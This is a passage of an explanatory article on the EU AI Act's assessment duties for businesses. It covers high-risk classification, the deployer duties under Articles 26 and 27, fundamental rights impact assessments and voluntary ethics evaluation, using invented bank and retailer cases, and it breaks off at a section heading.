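# The EU AI Act's assessment duties for businesses and voluntary AI ethics evaluation

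## What do the AI Act and AI ethics evaluation each ask of a business?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU published the final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in July 2024. A second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act bans a small number of AI practices, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and imposes few requirements on most other AI systems.

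AI ethics evaluation is older than the AI Act and much less strictly defined. The term covers any structured, voluntary examination of an AI system for likely harms or against ethical principles. One company may use a two-page checklist, another a workshop or an outside audit.

Whether a business's existing ethics reviews count towards its legal duties under the AI Act depends first on which duties it has. The Act contains two main assessments and normally places them on different companies. The company that makes a high-risk system normally carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market or into service. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use, which examines what the system may do to the rights of the people it affects. A company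 that buys its AI from someone else therefore usually doesn't have to do a conformity assessment, but it may have to do a FRIA.

### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, presents the law as a pyramid with four levels. At the top are nine prohibited practices. They include social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to fill a recognition database, and inferring people's emotions at work or in school. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. A company cannot assess its way out of a ban. (Police forces are a partial exception: the Act allows live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, and a completed FRIA is one of the conditions.)

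Nearly all of the Act's assessment provisions concern high-risk systems. The duties for the kind of system in this section's examples apply from 2 December 2027.

The third level, transparency, aims to help people recognise when they are interacting with AI (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). It also includes rules on labelling AI-generated or manipulated content, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission.

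All other AI systems fall into the lowest risk level, where one duty still applies. Providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its risk, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. This duty is light, and the 2026 amendments made it lighter by no longer requiring companies to aim for a "sufficient level" of literacy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, labels the lowest level "not regulated", which is accurate apart from the literacy duty.

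The levels attach to uses, so one underlying technology can appear at several of them. A language model that drafts a shop's newsletter is a minor matter in law. Build the same model into a tool that ranks job applicants and the tool is high-risk. (The Act also has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whose duties fall on the companies that supply the models.)

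### Providers and deployers

The Act divides most of its duties between two roles, providers and deployers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines both. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

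A bank that builds and runs its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU.

The provider of a high-risk system has the heavier duties. It must manage risk throughout the system's life, meet quality criteria for training and test data, and draw up technical documentation. A conformity assessment shows whether a system meets requirements like these. The Act's definition of the term does not name who performs the assessment, but its definition of "substantial modification" refers to the initial assessment "carried out by the provider". The amending law, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also makes the provider responsible for the procedure for AI in many regulated products. A company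 that alters a system in certain ways can legally become its provider and take on these duties.

Most deployers of high-risk systems have duties too, chiefly to use the system as instructed, to oversee it and to monitor it. Only some owe a FRIA. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* has two parts:

- Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, owe one for almost every high-risk use in the Act's own list, the exception being safety components in critical infrastructure.
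- Any deployer, however private, owes one if it uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

A great many private companies fall outside both parts, including some whose systems can do people serious harm.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route applies to a system that is a product covered by the EU product safety legislation listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The system is high-risk if that legislation requires a third party to assess the product before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the laws on toys and medical devices as examples.

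The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The second route matters more to most businesses. It covers the uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The headings are broader than the entries beneath them. The employment entries, for instance, include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and monitoring workers' performance, but not a chatbot that explains the holiday policy to new staff. Whether a system falls under an entry depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials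 and technical documentation. A buyer therefore relies a good deal on the vendor's documents to tell whether a system is on the list.

There is also a way out of Annex III. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the Act gives four situations in which that holds:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a human has already done;
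- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a human properly reviews the result;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A provider that relies on this exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, economic situation or reliability.

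The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of how this works in practice. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for these examples, but they came out in May, and details may change because they are still a draft. In recruitment, the Commission exempts a tool that schedules interviews and one that checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register. A tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters are free to override the ranking, because the ranking remains a primary input to their decision. Many vendors describe their products as mere decision support, but on the Commission's reading that description does little to settle whether a product is high-risk.

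### How ethics evaluation grew out of principles

From about 2016, professional bodies, technology companies and governments began to publish lists of values that AI should respect. The engineers' association IEEE released a first version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016, and Google published its AI principles in 2018. Fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability recur across these lists.

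Ethical principles were also hard to use. A bank that commits to fairness still doesn't know which groups' approval rates to compare, or how large a gap should concern it. Ethics evaluation is meant to address this by having one party turn the principle into questions or tests, which another party must complete for a particular system.

The most influential European attempt was a set of voluntary ethics guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that advised the Commission. The Commission set up the group in June 2018, and the guidelines appeared nine months later (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). According to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the group held that AI must be lawful, ethical and robust to be trustworthy. The group therefore did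 not offer ethics as a substitute for obeying the law.

The document moves from the abstract to the concrete. According to an online summary, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the first chapter derives ethical principles from fundamental rights and the second translates them into seven "key requirements", which systems should meet throughout their life cycle. In outline they are:

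- **Human agency and oversight:** the system serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and remains under appropriate human control.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** it copes with problems, resists tampering and keeps unintended harm low.
- **Privacy and data governance:** it complies with data protection rules and uses data of high quality and integrity.
- **Transparency:** people can trace and explain what it does, and they know when they are dealing with AI.
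- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** its makers involve a range of people, promote equal access and avoid unfair bias.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** it is sustainable, and someone monitors its long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for outcomes. Cano Abadía (2019) lists auditability, risk management and access to redress under this heading.

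Even these requirements are still some way from a form that a compliance officer could fill in. Freshfields' *Building trustworthy AI*, a law firm's commentary from the time, questioned how they would be applied in practice and suggested ethics committees like those in healthcare, with members independent enough to earn public trust. The group itself wrote an assessment list to put the seven requirements into practice, which the Commission piloted with companies and other stakeholders. The revised version came out in 2020 as ALTAI, a self-assessment questionnaire.

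### Where the Act refers to the 2019 guidelines

The legislators considered the guidelines when they wrote the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7* reproduces a passage stating that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* refers to them more fully. Recitals are part of a law's preamble and help courts interpret its articles, but they impose no duties of their own.

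Recital 27 lists the expert group's seven headings and describes them as "seven non-binding ethical principles". The group had called them requirements, and the weaker label was presumably chosen to distinguish them from the Act's binding requirements. Designers and users of AI models should apply the principles "when possible". The principles "should in any case serve as a basis" for codes of conduct, and the recital encourages industry, academics, civil society and standards bodies to take them into account in voluntary best practices and standards. Its wording on fairness is narrower than one might expect, since it refers to discriminatory impacts and unfair biases "that are prohibited by Union or national law". An ethics evaluation can also examine treatment that is lawful but looks unfair.

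artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95* provides for two kinds of voluntary code of conduct. Under the first, companies apply some or all of the Act's high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. This extends the law's own content and need not involve the EU's ethics guidelines. The second kind covers every AI system and is open to deployers as well as providers. The article lists five possible elements for it, and "applicable elements" of the EU's ethical guidelines are only one. The others are environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design, and the prevention of harm to vulnerable people and to gender equality. The list is expressly open-ended. These codes should also have clear objectives and performance indicators, which ethics principles by themselves lack. People sometimes summarise Article 95 as encouraging voluntary codes built on the seven principles,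 but the recital supports that summary better than the article does.

Neither provision requires a business to do anything. Article 95 requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to facilitate codes. A single company may write its own code, but the article does not make following a code proof that a high-risk system complies with the law.

### Two invented cases

This section uses two made-up companies to distinguish the duties. The first is a bank that buys a credit-scoring system from a software vendor and uses it to score 40,000 loan applicants a year. The applicants fall into two groups, which could be defined by sex, ethnic origin or another protected characteristic.

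| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30,000 | 18,000 | 60% | 12,000 |
| Group B | 10,000 | 4,500 | 45% | 5,500 |
| Total | 40,000 | 22,500 | 56.25% | 17,500 |

Group B's approval rate is three quarters of group A's, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the bank approved group B at group A's rate, 1,500 more people would get loans each year. The gap alone does not show that the system discriminates unlawfully, because the groups may differ in income or repayment history, but the bank should be able to explain it.

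The bank's legal position is fairly clear. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists scores that support consumer credit and mortgage decisions as high-risk examples. According to *Recital 58*, the reason is that such scores determine people's access to money and essential services. Scoring a person's creditworthiness from their personal data is also profiling, so the exemption does not apply. The vendor, as the provider, must ensure that the conformity assessment is done. The bank, as the deployer, must carry out a FRIA because Article 27 specifically names credit scoring.

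The second company is a private retailer that buys a tool to rank job applicants. This tool is also high-risk, and the Commission's description of such a tool mentions the danger that it ranks candidates of one gender lower or excludes candidates with disabilities. The vendor again handles conformity assessment. The retailer does not have to carry out a FRIA, because it provides no public service and recruitment is not among the uses for which every deployer must do one. It must still meet a deployer's ordinary duties and comply with discrimination law. Like the bank, it may also need a data protection impact assessment, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires before high-risk processing of personal data. Any wider assessment of the tool's effects on applicants before the retailer starts using it would be voluntary.

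## What must a business assess when it uses a high-risk system, and from when?

The bank and the retailer share most of their duties. Article 26 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's amended text, applies to every deployer of a high-risk system, public or private. It mostly covers how the deployer runs the system and does not require a written assessment before first use. The bank must also complete a FRIA, which is such an assessment. These duties start on 2 December 2027, although some systems that reach the market before then may stay outside the rules for years.

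### The duties that call for judgement

A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions. This takes little judgement when the instructions are clear. If the vendor has limited its ranking tool to office jobs, the retailer has to stop a warehouse manager from using it to hire drivers.

Human oversight is harder to assess. The deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and decides how to staff and organise the oversight measures the provider indicates. The retailer must therefore decide whether a recruiter who receives a ranked list of 300 applicants understands the tool well enough to notice a bad ranking, and whether she has the time and authority to overrule it. Article 26 provides no test for this. The Commission must publish guidelines on the article, but the law sets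 no deadline for them.

Deployers must also ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The bank feeds its own customer records into the credit-scoring system, so this duty clearly applies to it. The retailer may control very little of the data if applicants upload their CVs straight to the vendor's platform. If the bank's system relies heavily on past borrowing, the bank has to decide whether to use it to score people who have recently moved to the country and have no local borrowing record.

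The deployer monitors the system on the basis of the instructions for as long as it is in use and, where relevant, passes what it learns back to the provider. If the deployer suspects that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems.

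The Act has no numerical threshold for suspending use of a system. Suppose the bank's approval rate for group B falls from its usual 45% to 35% one quarter. With about 2,500 applicants from the group, about 875 would get loans instead of about 1,125. The cause could be a harmless change in who applied or a fault in the system. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the bank has to estimate both.

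If the bank concludes that the system has discriminated unlawfully, this is probably also a "serious incident", because that term includes breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The bank must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to any importer or distributor and the authorities.

A financial institution that is subject to EU rules on internal governance meets the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. This provision covers only monitoring, so on a plain reading the duties to report and suspend still apply. But whether a bank regularly compares groups A and B may then depend on procedures that deal more with credit losses than with fairness.

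The bank also needs to know who belongs to which group. If the groups differ by ethnic origin, that information is sensitive data, and the GDPR restricts its use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, now lets deployers process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also protect the data, share it with nobody and delete it afterwards. The provision doesn't require the bank to look for bias.

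Much of this depends on the provider, whose instructions determine the permitted use, the oversight measures and the basis for monitoring. If those instructions lack detail, the deployer has little information to work with. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human supervision, make this problem worse. They argue that agents widen the information gaps between providers and deployers, and that duties relying on provider disclosure work badly when many companies share responsibility. This argument applies less to a credit score, which is a fairly contained product. It would apply more if the retailer bought a tool that finds candidates, writes to them and screens their replies by itself.

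### The procedural duties

The rest of Article 26 is mostly administration. A deployer must:

- keep the system's automatic logs, so far as it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and normally for at least six months;
- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace;
- tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them or to help make those decisions;
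- use the information that the provider supplies when it carries out a DPIA, if the GDPR requires one;
- cooperate with the authorities.

The third duty is the one that protects the retailer's job applicants, who are not yet its workers. The fourth is only partly procedural. Article 26 specifies which documents the deployer is to use, but the DPIA itself requires a judgement about risks to people. For the retailer, the DPIA may be the only assessment that EU law requires before the tool goes live.

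Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and they may not use a listed system that is missing from it. (Article 26 has further rules on identifying people from recorded images, which mainly concern the police.)

### Who must carry out a FRIA

Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for nearly every high-risk use listed in Annex III. Other deployers must do so only for credit scoring and for life and health insurance pricing. The Act's preamble links "public services" to areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing.

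Some of the results are not obvious:

| Deployer and use | FRIA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bank scores people who apply for loans | Yes | Credit scoring counts for every deployer |
| Retailer scores customers for instalment credit | Yes | Same rule, though the retailer is not a bank |
| Retailer ranks job applicants | No | Private company, no public service, and recruitment is not one of the two uses |
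| City council ranks job applicants | Yes | Public body |
| Health insurer sets individual premiums | Yes | Health insurance pricing counts for every deployer |
| Motor insurer sets individual premiums | No | The entry covers only life and health insurance |
| Bank looks for payment fraud | No | The credit entry excludes fraud detection |

The main objection to the scope of Article 27 is that, outside credit and insurance, the duty depends on the deployer's status and not on how much harm the system can do. The council and the retailer might buy the same tool from the same vendor, and a rejected applicant loses the same chance of a job either way. The Act's criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list, set out in Article 7, support the objection. The Commission must consider, among other things, how much people depend on the outcome, how unequal the power is between them and the deployer,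 and how easily the outcome can be reversed. On those criteria, a job applicant is about as exposed as a loan applicant.

Article 27 does not explain the limit. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have required an assessment from deployers of nearly every Annex III system, so the final scope was a compromise. The most likely reason for it is cost. The recitals of the 2026 amendments repeatedly cite the burden of compliance. Legislators also rewrote two paragraphs of Article 27 that year to simplify the assessment, but they did not change its scope.

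Starting with public bodies can also be defended on its merits, since nobody can take a benefits claim to a competitor and discrimination law already protects job applicants. But the cost argument looks weak for a company like the retailer, which will probably have to write a DPIA on the same tool anyway.

Widening the duty would probably take new legislation. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but a new entry would not oblige ordinary private companies to carry out a FRIA, because Article 27 names the two entries that do. The Act does allow member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, although it is less clear whether that covers job applicants.

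### When a provider declares a listed system not high-risk

The duties in Articles 26 and 27 do not apply to a system on the Annex III list if it is not high-risk. Under Article 6(3) and (4), the provider assesses this itself, and Article 6 does not require an authority to approve the assessment in advance. The provider must put its reasoning in writing before it markets the system or puts it into service, and give the document to a national authority on request.

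Like the bank's vendor, the retailer's vendor can't use this exemption, because ranking applicants is also profiling. The vendor of a tool that only schedules interviews can use it.

The 2026 amendments kept the documentation and registration requirements but shortened the entry in the EU database. The provider no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the member states where the system is available. It must still enter its contact details, the system's name, intended purpose and status, and the condition on which it relies. According to the European Union's recitals, this lowers costs without weakening protection.

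This is still a loss for buyers. A company that looks up the scheduling tool will learn that the vendor relies on the "narrow procedural task" condition, but the entry won't include the vendor's reasons. Those are in a file that the Act doesn't oblige the vendor to show to anyone but the authorities. A buyer should ask for that file before signing, since its own duties depend on whether the vendor is right.

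### Fines

Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provisions that it lists. Article 26 is on the list and Article 27 is not. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million if it failed to suspend a system when Article 26 required it to. Article 99(4) sets no such maximum for a bank that skips its FRIA. (For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the ceiling is whichever of the two amounts is lower.)

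Skipping the FRIA is still an infringement. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. The bank's penalty will therefore depend on national law. A separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover applies to anyone who gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A bank that fabricated a FRIA when an authority asked for one would be liable for this fine.

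A public authority that skips the FRIA arguably breaches Article 26 too, because that article requires it to register its use of the system, and it can't complete the entry without a summary of the FRIA's findings. But each member state decides how far it fines its own public bodies, and private deployers have no such registration duty. If national penalties turn out to be light, a bank's compliance department that ranks its tasks by maximum fine will put the FRIA below keeping logs.

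### The dates and the 2026 delay

| Date | What starts to apply to deployers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions and the first version of the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 26 and 27 for systems on the Annex III list |
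| 2 August 2028 | Article 26 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for Annex I products by a year.

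The legislators' stated reason was that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

Missing standards are mainly a problem for providers, who would use them to show that their systems conform. Even without standards, a deployer can train its staff and decide who may overrule the system. But it needs the provider's documentation, which is likely to arrive late if the provider is waiting for standards.

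The 2028 date applies to companies that use high-risk AI in products such as lifts or medical devices. They will have Article 26 duties, but will need a FRIA only if the system is also on the Annex III list. AI in cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery is largely outside the Act's high-risk chapter. For a factory that runs machines with an AI safety component, the relevant rules will mostly be in machinery law.

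### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts many older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the rules start to apply, its operators, including deployers, must comply only once the system undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption also covers copies that the provider sells later, because the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model lawfully reached the EU market.

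Suppose the vendor sells its credit-scoring system to a first customer in June 2027, and the bank buys an identical copy in March 2029. The bank's copy is exempt even though the bank bought it fifteen months after the rules took effect, so the bank has no duties under Article 26 and does not have to carry out a FRIA.

If the vendor significantly redesigns the system in 2030, the exemption ends and the vendor must comply in full. Recital 39 mentions only the provider's duties, but the article covers all operators, so the bank's duties presumably begin then too. It is less clear whether the bank must carry out a FRIA, because the Act applies that duty to the first use of a system and the bank will already have used this one for a year. The sensible reading is that a redesigned system counts as a new one.

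It is also unclear how large a change has to be. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the trigger as substantial modification. The Act defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An older system may never have had a conformity assessment, so the definition is only a rough guide.

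Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed them. This date applies only to older systems, so a ministry that starts using a newly launched Annex III system in 2028 must comply straight away. Private companies that provide public services must carry out FRIAs, as public bodies do, but the wording of the 2030 deadline refers only to public authorities. On that wording, a private school could keep using an older admissions system after 2030 without a FRIA, unless the vendor had also designed it for public authorities.

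The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid changing their designs afterwards. Many systems will probably come under the rules within a few years because most software changes often, but a credit-scoring model can run for a long time without a redesign.

### What binds deployers already

Four sets of duties apply now, and they apply to older systems too.

The first is the list of prohibited practices, which carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Most of the bans cover use as well as sale, so a deployer can be liable even if a vendor supplied the system. The newest ban is narrower for deployers, who break it only if they use a system in order to produce the forbidden images or other material, not if it produces them by accident.

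The AI literacy duty covers staff and other people who operate AI systems on the company's behalf. The company must consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. Legislators said they softened the duty in the 2026 amendments because the original wording did not suit every company and burdened small ones most. Article 99(4) lists neither the literacy duty nor Article 27.

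The transparency duties in Article 50 cover a few uses of AI. A deployer must tell people when it exposes them to emotion recognition or to a system that sorts them by their biometric data. It must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. It must also disclose when text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties have exceptions, mainly for law enforcement. A shop that reads customers' emotions from their faces has had to tell them so since August 2026, and the system will also count as high-risk from December 2027.

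The fourth duty, the DPIA, comes from the GDPR and applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable. The bank will almost certainly need one to score 40,000 people a year, even if its system is old enough to be exempt from the FRIA, and the retailer will probably need one too. Of the four duties, only the DPIA requires either company to assess, before using its system, how it may affect applicants.

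## How is a fundamental rights impact assessment carried out?

Before the bank first uses its credit-scoring system, it must write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 of the AI Act specifies what the document must contain but gives no method for judging how serious a risk to someone's rights is.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations that develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that few are aware of the full range of rights at stake. The report draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland and other countries. Interviews can't show how common the problem is, but people who volunteer to discuss AI and rights with an EU agency are probably better informed than most.

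### The six elements

Article 27(1) requires the deployer to set out:

- (a) the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- (b) how long and how often it intends to use the system;
- (c) the categories of people and groups that this use is likely to affect;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
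- (e) how it will put human oversight into practice, following the instructions for use;
- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

Much of this is description that a competent project manager could write in a few days. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo et al., 2025) identifies element (d) as the crucial one. It is also the hardest, because the deployer has to consider every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that the system might affect, and most companies have experience with only one or two.

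Element (f) covers only what the deployer does once harm occurs. Apart from human oversight, Article 27 doesn't require measures to prevent the harm. It also doesn't set a level of risk at which the deployer must stop. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have barred deployers from using a system if they could find no plan to mitigate the risks, but the final law left this out. The GDPR is stricter. If a DPIA shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

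A bank could rate a risk as very high, report it and still use the system without breaching Article 27. But the bank might well breach discrimination law, and the report would then be evidence against it.

### Updating the assessment, notifying the authority and borrowing from a DPIA

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on a FRIA it has already done or on an existing assessment by the provider. Reusing its own FRIA will save the bank work if it extends the same loan process to a second brand. The provider's assessment is less useful, since the provider doesn't know the bank's applicants or staff.

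The deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any of the six elements has changed. Some changes are obvious, such as a decision to use the scores for mortgages as well as consumer loans. A gradual shift in who applies is much easier to miss, and Article 27 sets no fixed date for the bank to review the assessment.

The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results by sending in a completed template. For a bank, this authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Article 27 doesn't make the deployer wait for approval. (Deployers may be exempt from notification if an authority has allowed a system onto the market without a conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security.)

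The 2026 amendments changed how the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) relates to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Under the original Article 27(4), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, if a DPIA already met some of the same obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it. It was unclear whether this meant a separate document or a supplement to the DPIA. The amended paragraph, as reproduced by rgpd.com, lets the deployer either cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or include them in it.

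The bank can therefore describe its loan process and data once and use the text in both assessments. The permission covers only obligations that the DPIA "already" meets, so a DPIA that doesn't cover discrimination can't fill that part of the FRIA. If the form relies heavily on cross-references instead of copied text, the authority will also have to ask for the DPIA before it can judge the assessment.

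Mantelero, whose rating method is described below, is sceptical about how much a DPIA can contribute. He argues that companies which assess other rights through a DPIA end up justifying their decisions in data protection terms, which hides the reasoning about those other rights (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). A refused applicant in group B may have no complaint about how the bank handled her data.

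### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to complete. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission's AI Office developed the draft with input from FRA. The draft is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1) and guides the deployer through the assessment.

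A draft explanatory notice accompanies it and gives guidance on which deployers need a FRIA, when they must carry one out and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The last point matters a great deal to a company that buys its AI, because it can't complete element (d) properly without the provider's information.

The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office is also recruiting deployers to try the template on one of their own systems, and they had until 4 December 2026 to express interest. If too many volunteer, the office may select among them to balance uses, company types and sizes, and member states. The trials should help show whether ordinary compliance staff can answer the questions. They may reveal less about reluctant companies, since every participant will have volunteered.

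Deployers will need to use the final template for both the FRIA and the notification. The Commission plans to turn it into an automated tool on its online information platform for the AI Act. A company can do its analysis in another format, but it will have to transfer the results into the template. The consultation closes ten and a half months before the duty starts on 2 December 2027, so a bank that wants to launch a system that winter would be wise to start from the draft. The draft's questions may change, but the law already sets the six elements that the assessment must cover.

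### Mantelero's method for rating harm

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed the most detailed method discussed here for element (d). *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the method, and *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts it for researchers applying for EU funding. The Commission's research department published the 2026 paper, with a disclaimer that it isn't official EU guidance. The 2026 paper cites only the original Act, so its content predates the 2026 amendments.

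In the first step, scoping, the assessor describes the system, its context and the people it affects, and then identifies the rights it could harm. An annex to the 2026 version gives examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the Charter. It lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance under consumer protection, which a bank could easily overlook if it thought only of privacy and discrimination.

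The assessor then takes one right at a time and rates four factors as low, medium, high or very high:

1. **Probability:** how likely the harm is to happen.
2. **Exposure:** how many of the people identified it could reach.
3. **Gravity:** how badly it would affect them.
4. **Effort:** how hard it would be for them to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

The assessor combines probability and exposure into a likelihood rating, and gravity and effort into a severity rating. A final matrix combines these into the overall impact on that right. The assessor then chooses measures to reduce the risk, repeats the ratings as if those measures were in place, and records what is left as residual risk.

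The effort needed to correct an error is the factor that people outside this field are least likely to think of. Two errors may be equally serious when they happen, but a customer might correct one with a phone call and need a lawyer for the other.

Mantelero doesn't convert the levels into numbers or average them across rights. A score of 6.4 for discrimination would look like a measurement, but it would be no more accurate than "high" because it would rest on the same judgements. If a system posed a very high risk to non-discrimination and a low risk to three other rights, the average would be near the low end, and a manager who saw only that average would have no reason to worry. With separate ratings, the company has to address the risk of discrimination.

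He is also critical of models that consist mainly of questionnaires. Questions help an assessor notice risks, but a list of answers doesn't show which risks are large enough to need action. Article 27 calls the Commission's template a questionnaire, so this criticism could also apply to the official form, depending on how the final version handles element (d).

### The Catalan template and software

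Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, based its FRIA model on this method and presented it to the Catalan parliament on 28 January 2025. APDCAT's press release, *Model RIA*, describes the model as the first FRIA methodology in Europe to be applied to specific cases. According to DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025), a page from Mantelero's university, Mantelero led the project, and public and private bodies took part.

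The Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) drew two lessons from the trials in an entry for an international privacy award. Companies should involve their internal experts throughout, and the team should include people who know AI, fundamental rights and risk management. The bank's compliance department therefore shouldn't write the FRIA alone. It needs help from people who know how the score works and from others who know how loan officers use it when they're busy.

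The authority also lists the model's adopters, including the Catalan government and the data protection authorities of Croatia and the Basque Country. Their adoption suggests that other institutions find the model usable, but it doesn't show that the model catches harms a looser review would miss. The Catalan trials aren't independent support for the method either, since the model's designer also ran the project.

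DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, later combined the DPIA and the FRIA in one form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. It opens with questions that serve both assessments, including whether the project uses personal data, involves a banned AI practice or could affect anyone's fundamental rights, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same result. The user then completes the DPIA, followed by a scoping questionnaire and a set of risk tables in Mantelero's order.

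In the 64-page form, the DPIA takes up 40 pages and the FRIA the last five. Some of this imbalance is harmless because the shared description comes first and the risk tables are compact. But an employee who is tired by the time they reach the FRIA on page 60 may well treat the remaining rights as an appendix to data protection, a habit Mantelero criticises.

In October 2026 APDCAT released free software for the same purpose. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the software runs on Windows, macOS and Linux and rates four risk indicators for each right affected. Such software can stop people from skipping a factor or combining the levels inconsistently, but somebody still has to decide whether a wrongly refused loan is a "medium" or a "high" harm.

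### The bank works through the six elements

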